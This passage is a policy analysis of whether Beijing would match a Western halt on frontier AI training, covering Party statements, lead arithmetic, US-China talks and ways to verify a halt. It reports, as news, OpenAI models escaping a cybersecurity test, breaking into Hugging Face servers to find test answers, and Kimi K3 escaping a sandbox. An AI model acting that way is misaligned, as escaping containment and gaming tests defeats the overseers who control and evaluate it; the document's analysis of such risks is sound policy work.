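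Others reached a similar conclusion about the Party's priorities. Thorbecke argues in the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026), a French translation of Chen's article with a commentary, finds that the Party mainly fears losing control of the political process. These fears lead more naturally to controls on release than on training, because a model cannot spread rumours until people can use it.

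Chen's proposals could still help with a halt. He asked for closer coordination between departments, a supervision platform that would monitor AI risks and give early warnings, and faster work on laws covering research and development as well as use. The government now lacks all three. Whatever the minister's original reason for building the platform, it could detect a dangerous model if it tracked what happens inside laboratories.

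Chen also has reasons to oppose a halt. In David Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen opens his account of Xi's guidance with AI's role as a strategic industry. He describes innovation as the main driving force and security as the minimum requirement. In an earlier article, published in April in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, he named six kinds of threat to China, including the technology contest between great powers, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). If Chen regards losing that contest as a threat to national security, he would need strong evidence of danger before he backed a halt that might make China lose.

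#### The warning in *Qiushi*

Two months later, on 16 November, *Qiushi* described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change in policy.

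Party publications had described AI quite differently a few months earlier. In June, Yang Jianlei wrote in the Party magazine *Hongqi Wengao* that AI was a new tool of production with no consciousness or judgment, and that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes. A July commentary in *Qiushi* called in its title for technology to remain a human tool forever. Both pieces were about what AI is and what people should use it for, and an AI system could cause the kind of disaster that *Qiushi* described in November without being conscious.

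In July, the commentator Zhong Yan wrote on *Qiushi*'s website about an incident in which two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a cybersecurity test. They had no direct internet access, but they found a security flaw and got online. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test and broke into its servers. Zhong compared them to a student who leaves an exam to search the teacher's desk for the answers. In Zhong's account, the models were pursuing a narrow goal, without malice, and had the tools to remove whatever stood in the way.

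Zhong concluded that loss of control was a real risk, but wrote that people should never respond by refusing to develop and use AI, and should speed up its governance as they develop it. Zhong asked the world's leading companies to proceed with caution but did not define caution. Zhong also presented the incident as a product of American policy, accusing that policy of relying on the market and neglecting safety.

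Together, these statements are good evidence that senior Chinese officials know about the risk and allow the Party's own outlets to discuss it. Several go beyond what a government would need to say just to please foreigners, since *Qiushi* is written mainly for Party members. They are much weaker evidence that the leaders have considered a halt.

### The case against slowing down

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. The Straits Times reported that China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering". Le Grand Continent observed that Chinese leaders and technology executives had otherwise stayed quiet about the speed of AI development. Chinese readers could still follow the debate. Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* translates a *Global Times* report, carried by the website Guangming Online on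 10 September, that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

Distrust of American motives probably explains part of the reaction. Xi combined his warning in Shanghai with a complaint about countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others. Chen complained that some countries cited national security to restrict access to advanced technology. An official who sees chip controls as an attempt to hold China back could easily see a request to slow down the same way, particularly when it comes from companies that are ahead.

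China's economic plans also depend on AI. Yang's article quotes the 15th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2026, on the need to "deepen and expand" AI Plus, the national programme for using AI throughout the economy. According to Cowhig's summary, the State Council's 2025 plan for AI Plus covers science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Ten days after *Qiushi* warned about human survival, People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) presented an AI-driven economy as a new engine of China's development.

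Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, supports both the warnings and the push for growth. Ten months after he warned about weapons at CnAISDA's session in Shanghai, he wrote an article for *Qiushi* that repeated Xi's view that developing AI faster was a strategic question for the country. Yu may see no contradiction, since Chinese policy asks officials to promote development and safety together. But if his institute found a dangerous model, he would have to decide whether development or safety came first.

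#### Whether a narrow halt would hurt the plan

Hospitals, factories and city governments could keep using existing AI models under a ban on large training runs. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng contrasts American bets on a breakthrough to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, with a Chinese focus on specialised systems that bring practical returns. If that were the whole of Chinese policy, Beijing would give up fairly little by banning large training runs.

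Evidence is growing that Beijing also wants to build frontier AI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that the new Five-Year Plan names AGI separately from general-purpose large models. In 2017 the Chinese term for AGI could safely be read as "general-purpose AI", but that reading doesn't fit a plan that lists the two as separate goals. AI Plus also includes automated research and engineering, so a pause covering the use of AI to build better AI would stop part of the plan.

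### What Chinese scientists and developers say

Zeng Yi, one of CnAISDA's leading figures, has made the clearest Chinese argument for slowing down. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. In a People's Daily dialogue (2026), he said it would be better to slow down a little and build a solid foundation for safety than to rush and endanger humanity. An English version ran in China Daily under the headline "Better slow than sorry" (*Superintelligence development*, 2026).

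Zeng's argument is technical as well as moral. Developers now teach models human values largely by training them on people's judgments of their answers, and he thinks this method probably won't work on a superintelligent system. He wants an international body with the power to enforce rules. The Party's main newspaper printed the dialogue, which shows that a Chinese scientist can publicly recommend slowing down. But in it, Zeng and his interviewer directed much of their criticism at developed countries that they thought were racing ahead without rules, and neither asked Beijing to restrain any Chinese company.

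Zeng and Andrew Yao, who has also warned about existential risks, work at research institutions. The companies sound different. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Two months earlier, TC260 had singled out self-improvement as a danger in version 3.0 of its safety framework. In January, Zhipu and Tsinghua University had hosted the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, where leading figures from Moonshot, Alibaba's Qwen team and Tencent also spoke (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

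These developers may expect slower and less dangerous progress. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. ChinaTalk similarly finds that Chinese scientists mostly do not expect self-improvement to be a rapid explosion driven by software alone. If they are right, there would be time to notice and correct problems, and a halt would sacrifice a lot for little benefit. But they could be mistaken, and might then recognise the danger too late to do much about it.

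Companies can present limits milder than a pause, such as Zhipu's staged release and Moonshot's curbs on cyberattacks, as good engineering. A Chinese executive who publicly called for a national pause would take a bigger risk, because the call would contradict government strategy and the company needs officials' approval for filings and imported chips. The executives' silence is therefore weak evidence of what they think in private, or of how they would react if Beijing raised the subject first.

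### Three views of what Beijing would do

Optimists think Beijing could stop frontier AI faster than Washington could. Their best argument is that a few people can make the decision and only a few companies would have to obey it. Chinese leaders do not have to wait for a legislature, and a company is very unlikely to challenge them in court. Large companies responded quickly to the chip orders and to the rules on companion chatbots. In the United States, a president who ordered a halt without clear authority from Congress would probably face lawsuits. Gardels (2026) argues in *Why China Will Rule AI* that open societies are at a disadvantage in AI. He is writing about who will lead, but a political system that can concentrate effort on a technology may also be better able to end that effort.

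This argument is convincing for the first days of a halt but less so for the following months, when local enforcement might weaken and the economic cost would grow. It also holds only if the leaders have already decided to act.

Sceptics think Beijing could order a halt but does not want to. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from an American think tank, describes a Party that treats advanced AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and competition between great powers. The report was written to warn Americans about Chinese AI, so it probably stresses the most threatening interpretation. The easy precautions that Beijing has not taken are better evidence for the sceptics' view. There is no public sign that the CAC has added a test for dangerous capabilities to its filing, or that officials acted on Concordia AI's August warning. A government preparing to stop dangerous development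 would probably have done at least one of these.

The main objection to the sceptics is that the Party's leaders might not tolerate a machine that no one can control, just as they have spent decades preventing any organisation in China from becoming powerful enough to escape their authority. They might react to such a machine more harshly than an elected government would. Their priorities could therefore change very quickly after a serious incident, even if they have shown little interest in a precautionary halt.

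A third group of analysts could reasonably doubt that either government is ready for a real loss of control. Asia Society found a gap between expertise and authority in both capitals. When Hugging Face was broken into and when Kimi K3 escaped its British sandbox, neither Beijing nor Washington had a published procedure that required anyone to stop. In a faster incident, officials might spend the first hours working out which model was responsible and who was allowed to switch it off.

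All three views could be partly right, because they concern different steps. Beijing may be slow to detect a danger and reluctant to act on it, but very fast once it decides to act. Some future events would help show which step is the main obstacle.

| Event | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Officials delay a leading developer's training run after a bad test, without an accident | Beijing is willing to halt as a precaution |
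| Officials receive a similar result and restrict only the model's release | Beijing has the power but prefers to keep developing |
| Regulators begin testing unreleased models for dangerous abilities and set a threshold for action | Detection is improving |
| Central officials learn of a serious laboratory incident weeks late or from abroad | The government is not ready, however powerful it is |
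| All leading developers stop within days of an order, and smaller ones are still stopped months later | Beijing can enforce a halt as well as announce one |

Present evidence favours the sceptics who doubt that Beijing would order a precautionary halt. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes how Beijing might respond to a Chinese model with dangerous hacking abilities. In one scenario, the government starts licensing model releases based on their cyber capabilities. In another, it expects developers to share powerful models with ministries and large companies before releasing them more widely. Both are plausible extensions of what officials already do, and in both the developer can keep training.

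The *Qiushi* article is the best reason to think this could change. If Xi or the State Council repeated the article's warning about human survival in an official policy document, ministries would have to respond with plans, which might include a power to suspend training. So far the warning has appeared only in the journal, and Zhipu is still working on a model that trains itself.

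## Whether a Chinese halt could match a Western one

Chinese leaders might be more willing to stop frontier training if American developers had already stopped. Two American companies have temporarily held back training, but no Western government has ordered a halt, and the most prominent Western plan would only slow development.

### Western plans and powers

Anthropic's chief executive proposed that plan in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build its successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, just as poorly aligned, could take over the entire internet. Amodei thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models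 of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks extra time would be useful now because researchers can learn this from today's models.

Under Amodei's plan, frontier companies would give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees have. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where coordinating is legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to giving evaluators this access, and he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

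In his November follow-up, Amodei reported that the evaluators had started work. He also outlined an American law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. The law would set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the overall pace of frontier development. The speed limit could restrict training, but for now it is only a proposal.

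Anthropic's six-week delay affected training, but only the pretraining of its next model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced his company to pause model training too, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These cases show that American developers can stop when they choose to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

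The White House has asked for less. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities during training and deployment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for fixing problems. The committee could presumably stop a training run, but the accord does not require it to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding,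 but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

The European Commission has more legal power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules cover any developer that offers models in the EU, including Chinese companies. But Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, much as Article 2 of China's Interim Measures excludes work that is not offered to the public. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe has to prepare for the Act while training it, but the Commission has no clear power to stop the training.

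| Measure | Could it stop training? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | Yes, the pretraining of one model for at least six weeks | Anthropic, by its own choice |
| Amodei's proposed law | Possibly, through a speed limit | Nobody yet |
| White House accord | No, unless a company chooses to stop | Six American companies, voluntarily |
| EU AI Act | Not directly, though the Commission can restrict sales | Any developer offering a general-purpose model in the EU |

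### What a match would require

Some Chinese academics are following Western ideas for a pause. Fudan University has published an account of a proposed pause in which frontier laboratories in several countries would stop together, under the same conditions and subject to effective verification. Under the proposal, no laboratory would halt alone, because one that did would fall behind its competitors without making AI much safer. To stop "under the same conditions", China and the West would have to agree on what counts as dangerous, which activity to stop, and when to stop and restart it.

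People in both countries already worry about some of the same dangers. The White House accord covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, and Amodei stresses self-improving AI. TC260's safety framework also discusses self-improvement and loss of control. But the CAC mainly tests whether a chatbot gives unacceptable answers. If American evaluators found that a model could plan and carry out a cyberattack by itself, the CAC's published tests would have no comparable result for a Chinese model. American companies also have no common threshold, because the accord leaves each to set up its own controls.

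The amount of computing power used in training might be easier to agree on. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and China's draft export controls set a threshold of 10²⁶. But these thresholds trigger extra duties in Europe and an export licence requirement in China, not a halt. A model trained with less computing power could also still be dangerous.

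Governments could also stop different activities and both call the result a pause. Suppose the leading American companies delay pretraining for four months, and the CAC responds by refusing new filings for the same period. The Chinese companies would lose money but could continue pretraining.

To match the timing of a Western halt, China would need advance notice. Anthropic's delay began in November, but Amodei disclosed it only on the last day of that month, so a government relying on his essay would have started weeks late. Once Beijing knew, it could probably reach the leading developers within days, as it did with its instructions on Nvidia chips. A planned pause would be easier to match than one after an accident, when the affected company might stop training before telling anyone.

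When to restart may be the hardest thing to agree on. Anthropic delayed its run until January to improve security and alignment, and the company itself will judge whether it has done enough. The CAC could likewise resume filings whenever it was satisfied. If each side used its own standard, one would probably meet its standard first and have to decide whether to wait for the other. A fixed date would avoid that problem, but the danger might not be gone by then. A shared safety test would be better, though both governments would have to trust the testers and be able to check that nobody had resumed early.

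### How a pause changes the lead

StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". This is the judgment of one executive, who competes with the Chinese developers. The range describes the larger leads, so the usual gap may be shorter. But a comparison of public models could understate the gap if American companies keep their best models private for longer than Chinese companies do.

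If the leader is *L* months ahead and stops for *P* months while the follower continues at full pace, the lead falls to *L* − *P*. A leader six months ahead that stops for four months keeps a two-month lead. If it stops for a year, it restarts six months behind.

Now suppose China also halts training, but a month later. Chinese developers gain one month of progress before they stop, so the American lead falls from six months to five. The lead stays at five if both countries resume on the same date, but returns to six if China stops for the full four months, because American developers then work alone for one month. China's leaders would probably find it hard to accept staying stopped while their rival was training again.

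A Chinese freeze on releases alone would do nothing to protect the lead, because Chinese training would continue at full pace. After four months, a six-month lead would have shrunk to two. American officials who judged the race by public models alone could still think it was six months if Chinese companies had released nothing better. When the freeze ended, those companies could launch models with four months of accumulated progress.

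| Chinese response to a four-month Western halt | Remaining lead if it began at 6 months | Remaining lead if it began at 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps training at full pace | 2 | 8 |
| Stops and restarts at the same time as the West | 6 | 12 |
| Stops one month late, restarts at the same time | 5 | 11 |
| Stops one month late, for a full four months | 5, then 6 a month later | 11, then 12 a month later |
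| Freezes releases only | 2 | 8 |
| Keeps training, but at half its normal pace | 4 | 10 |

These figures assume that every American frontier company halts, which did not happen in November. A six-week halt by all of them would shorten the American lead by about the same amount. Anthropic delayed only pretraining and its American rivals did not have to stop, so the national lead probably changed much less, though Anthropic may have lost ground to those rivals.

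The calculation also assumes that a month of work always produces the same amount of progress. If AI speeds up AI research, as Amodei believes it now does, a six-month lead could represent far more progress than it did a year ago. A follower whose research began to speed up in this way while the leader was stopped could then overtake the leader sooner than the calculation implies.

#### Learning from the leader's models

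The last row of the table is possible because a follower may be unable to keep its normal pace once the leader stops. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The answers can show how to solve a problem step by step, so the developer avoids some of the trial and error that produced the stronger model.

DeepSeek demonstrated the method on its own models in January 2025. It trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them prepared with its R1 model. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent of the problems from an American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it directly by reinforcement learning instead.

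If Chinese developers depend on American models in this way, their progress will slow when those models stop improving. If *g* is the follower's pace during the pause as a share of its normal pace, the remaining lead is *L* − *gP*. At half the normal pace (*g* = 0.5), a four-month pause would shrink a six-month lead to four months, and the lead would take a year to disappear rather than six months.

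An American pause on training would probably not slow Chinese developers immediately. If American companies kept selling access to their existing models, a Chinese developer could keep learning from the best of them until its own model approached that level. A pause that also withheld new releases would cut off access to better models sooner, since Chinese developers could not copy models that had finished training but had not yet gone on sale.

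Nobody has published a reliable measure of *g*, and it may differ between companies. Distillation would matter more to a developer short of chips, because it can replace experiments that use a lot of compute. But Chinese developers also do original research, publish methods that others can build on, and use software to check answers during reinforcement learning, none of which requires access to an American model. It would therefore be unwise to plan a long American pause on the assumption that China would slow down by itself.

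#### How much time the lead could buy

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than his estimate of America's lead over China. If China continues at full pace, a one-year delay would shorten that lead by a year, whether American developers stop for one year or work at half speed for two.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei's reply to such worries, which is that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Export controls are the main example, since a shortage of chips would lower *g* even if Chinese developers never stopped. This is a good argument for delays of weeks or a few months. It is less convincing for a two-year delay, because even with a twelve-month lead at the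 start, the United States would avoid falling behind only if China slowed to half its pace or less.

Lifland thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would allow, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

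How much of its lead the United States would lose by pausing first depends on how long the talks take. If they took four months and Chinese developers kept working throughout, the United States would still be two to eight months ahead under Amodei's estimate. Talks lasting a year could eliminate the lead. Lifland's plan therefore requires an early decision about when to give up on the talks, and if Beijing knew the date, it could wait until then. But if Lifland is right about how long it will take to make AI safe, Amodei's approach would preserve the lead but leave too little time for that work.

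### Equal pauses and unequal positions

A Chinese official could object that even a perfectly matched pause would leave China behind. If both countries stopped and restarted together, China would still have weaker models and far less computing power. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would preserve the American lead, and in November he asked Washington to maintain export controls while seeking coordination with China. Chinese officials who already suspect that American security arguments are meant to hold China back could see such a pause as an agreement to stay second.

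A pause that covered only training could become more unequal over time if companies kept building data centres. American developers have better access to advanced chips, so they might restart with a larger advantage. The pause could also limit new chips, but China would then have to stop expanding its own chip industry while still behind.

China might still have reason to accept a pause while it was behind. Without one, American developers would continue too, and the gap could grow if AI speeds up AI research. Keeping a gap of six months might then be better for China than falling further behind. However, Chinese leaders would accept this argument only if they expected to lose ground. If they thought China was catching up, a pause would take away progress they expected to make.

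The danger of advanced AI gives China another reason to match a Western halt. A model that escaped its developer's control could do great harm in both countries, whichever one built it, so the country that is behind in AI would benefit if the leading country stopped dangerous development. This is the best argument for an equal pause, but both governments would have to believe the danger was real and close.

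An agreement could also stop developers at the same level of capability instead of on the same date. American developers would stop at an agreed ceiling, and Chinese developers could continue until they reached it. If the American lead were six months and Chinese developers did not distill American models, they would reach the ceiling about six months later. This would answer the Chinese complaint by removing the lead, which is why Washington would probably refuse. The agreement would also require a trustworthy measure of capability and a ceiling low enough that neither side's models were dangerous at that level.

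Washington could instead offer compensation, such as more chips for uses other than frontier training or a share in the benefits of safety research. Unequal arms agreements have worked for a time on similar terms. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and Britain, partly in return for limits on new fortifications in the Pacific. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. A pause that kept China in second place permanently might fail in the same way, so compensation seems better suited to a pause of limited length.

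### What Trump and Xi have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in the week before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the talks to press for a communication channel for AI incidents.

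The two governments' records of the September summit largely agree. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that China and the United States would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), describes the same two arrangements but calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It states that both leaders agreed to use Trump's term, though Xinhua still wrote "artificial intelligence". The difference is small, but a pause agreement would need much more precise definitions.

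It is unclear when either side would use the channel. Stan reports that the American side had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each government would have to tell the other. If an American model broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese hospital, the channel would be an obvious way to warn Beijing. If a test showed only that an unreleased model could do this, Washington might not count the result as an incident, even though such a finding could start a precautionary pause.

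The two governments also described the purpose of the dialogue differently. Beijing called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, supported dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". A bilateral agreement could establish a pause without a global regulator, but Kratsios's warning leaves little room for a joint body to judge when training could resume.

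There is no public confirmation that the dialogue has met since September. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the two countries had launched it. He might have meant that they had held a first formal session, or just that they had set the dialogue up. Neither government is known to have announced a session by the end of November, when the next one was due.

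Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, without defining it. The Chinese government's record, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no such agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure AI always stays under human control. It also reports that the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", but does not connect this plan with AI.

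The most specific American account came the next day from Bessent, who told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The reported guardrails may consist of this agreement. It could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it concerns how armed forces use AI and would not stop anyone from training a more capable model. Bessent also said that competition would not affect the agreement and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

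The Shenzhen meeting did not settle the disputes that would make a pause hard to negotiate. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among them. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. On the day of the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

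Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs and the trade truce already have to be decided. Officials could use the dialogue to define dangerous capabilities and the incident channel to give notice of a halt. They have not publicly discussed which stages of development a halt would cover or what would allow work to resume.

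## How outsiders could check that a halt is real

If Beijing announced that its developers had stopped training frontier models, Washington could confirm part of the claim from public records and satellite images. Confirming the rest would require Chinese cooperation, which no agreement yet provides for. Beijing could use the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September to announce the halt, but not to prove it.

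### What the filing lists would show

The CAC's lists of filed AI services are the easiest place to look. If the CAC froze its filings, provincial offices would stop adding entries. At the CAC's recent pace of approvals, the gap would be obvious. Outsiders could notice it within weeks, and the next national list would confirm it within about two months.

Such a gap would be good evidence that the CAC had stopped approving services, but almost no evidence that training had stopped, because a run that began the day after the announcement might not have led to a filing for months anyway. The CAC does not publish refusals, so a deliberate freeze could also look much like a slow review or a drop in applications.

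The lists could also make a real halt look false. If Beijing stopped frontier training but kept the filing procedure open, the totals would continue to rise as companies filed chatbots built on existing models. The lists don't show how much computing power went into a model, so foreign governments would have to look for the training itself.

### How much computing would cross a limit

Both governments would first have to agree on how much training to ban. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by researchers at MIRI, would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither.

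These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as much computing to train as the ban allows. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the treaty with three other proposals, one of which would ban training above 10²⁵ operations and two of which would ban it above 10²⁷.

The number of chips needed to cross a limit depends on how fast they work. MIRI's researchers use Nvidia's H100 as their unit. It performs up to 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format, and about twice as many in a less precise 8-bit format. They assume that a developer trains in the 8-bit format and gets half of the chip's maximum speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each H100 then performs about 989 trillion useful operations per second, or 8.5 × 10¹⁹ per day. One chip would take about 11,700 days to reach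 the 10²⁴ operations at which the ban starts, and 1,000 chips would take just under 12 days.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10²² (monitoring begins) | Time to 10²⁴ (ban begins) | Time to 10²⁶ (China's draft export threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

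Every time in the table would double if the developer used the 16-bit format or got only a quarter of the maximum speed.

MIRI's draft treaty would require countries to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would need a week to reach the treaty's monitoring threshold and two years to reach its ban, so smaller ones pose little risk. But a government would find it far harder to locate every group of 17 chips in another country than a few giant data centres. A training limit of 10²⁶ operations would be much easier to check, though it would allow runs a hundred times larger than the treaty would.

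Any fixed limit would also weaken over time. The treaty cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation model with about 4 × 10²² operations.

### Chip inventories

A chip inventory compares the number of AI chips that factories have made with the number that governments can locate. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies. Finding the chips is harder than finding their owners. Epoch identified which buildings house the chips for only 15 percent of the total, although it looked only for large sites.

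Foreign governments can do some of this counting without China's consent. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and three firms make the high-speed memory they need, so sales records outside China cover much of the supply. Smuggling makes those records less reliable, and counting chips does not show how their owners use them.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips worldwide might remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. One percent of those chips, gathered in one place, would be enough to cross the compute threshold in MIRI's ban in 28 hours.

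The treaty would therefore require each country to hand over, within 120 days, a register of its clusters that lists the location, type and number of chips. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Beijing would have to consent to all of this, and inspectors would still have to check that the register was complete.

### Satellite images and power use

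Outsiders can photograph data centres by satellite without the host country's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise a large data centre by its main halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment, using examples that include Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei, in northern China. The study also compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with what companies had announced, and found inconsistencies. Satellite images would therefore be a good check on a promise to stop building data centres, but they cannot show how many chips are in a finished building, or what kind.

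Satellite images also work poorly for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100 chips, which together draw around 10 megawatts. They base this on a single test, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Smaller sites have cooling equipment much like that of hospitals or offices. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government trying hard to hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would succeed.

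Judging by the table, satellites are far better suited to checking a limit of 10²⁶ operations than MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. A site with 1,000 H100s, probably too small to recognise in satellite images, would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations but only 12 days to reach 10²⁴.

Heat images can help show whether a site is active. SatVu, a company that sells them, told DataCentreNews UK that its satellites can record activity day and night, in detail as fine as 3.5 metres. If Beijing promised to shut down a data centre, a cold roof would be evidence that it had. But a site that stopped training and kept running chatbots would stay warm.

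Electricity records have the same weakness. Data centres use a lot of power at a steady rate, unlike most commercial buildings, but so do metal smelters and cryptocurrency mines. Foreigners would need the grid operator's cooperation to see the records, which in China requires the state's consent.

Outsiders have found secret Chinese construction before. A researcher publicly identified a missile silo field near Hami in July 2021, according to Carnegie Corporation. Finding a data centre would reveal less than finding a silo, which has only one plausible use, because a data centre can host a banned training run or a shopping website.

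### Inspections and records of computing work

Inspectors would have to go inside a facility to find out what its chips are doing. Under MIRI's draft treaty, Chinese and American inspectors would both be present at any facility whose operator wanted to start a monitored training run. They would check the training code, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission. Verification teams should also be able to reach declared clusters from at least one international airport within 12 hours.

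Inspectors can count chips and confirm that they are switched off, so a complete shutdown is fairly easy to check. But they would not find an undeclared site. The treaty allows challenge inspections in such cases, but they would need approval from a council that initially consists of the United States and China. The council makes most decisions by consensus, so either country might be able to block an inspection of its own sites.

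A halt that let chatbots keep running would be harder to check, since inspectors would have to tell permitted work from banned training on the same chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes several methods. A developer could keep records of its computing work and let inspectors rerun a small sample of it on a computer that both countries trust. If the results differed, the records would be wrong. Power sensors, or devices that copy the data passing between chips, could show whether the records covered all the work. Future chips might also keep their own secure logs.

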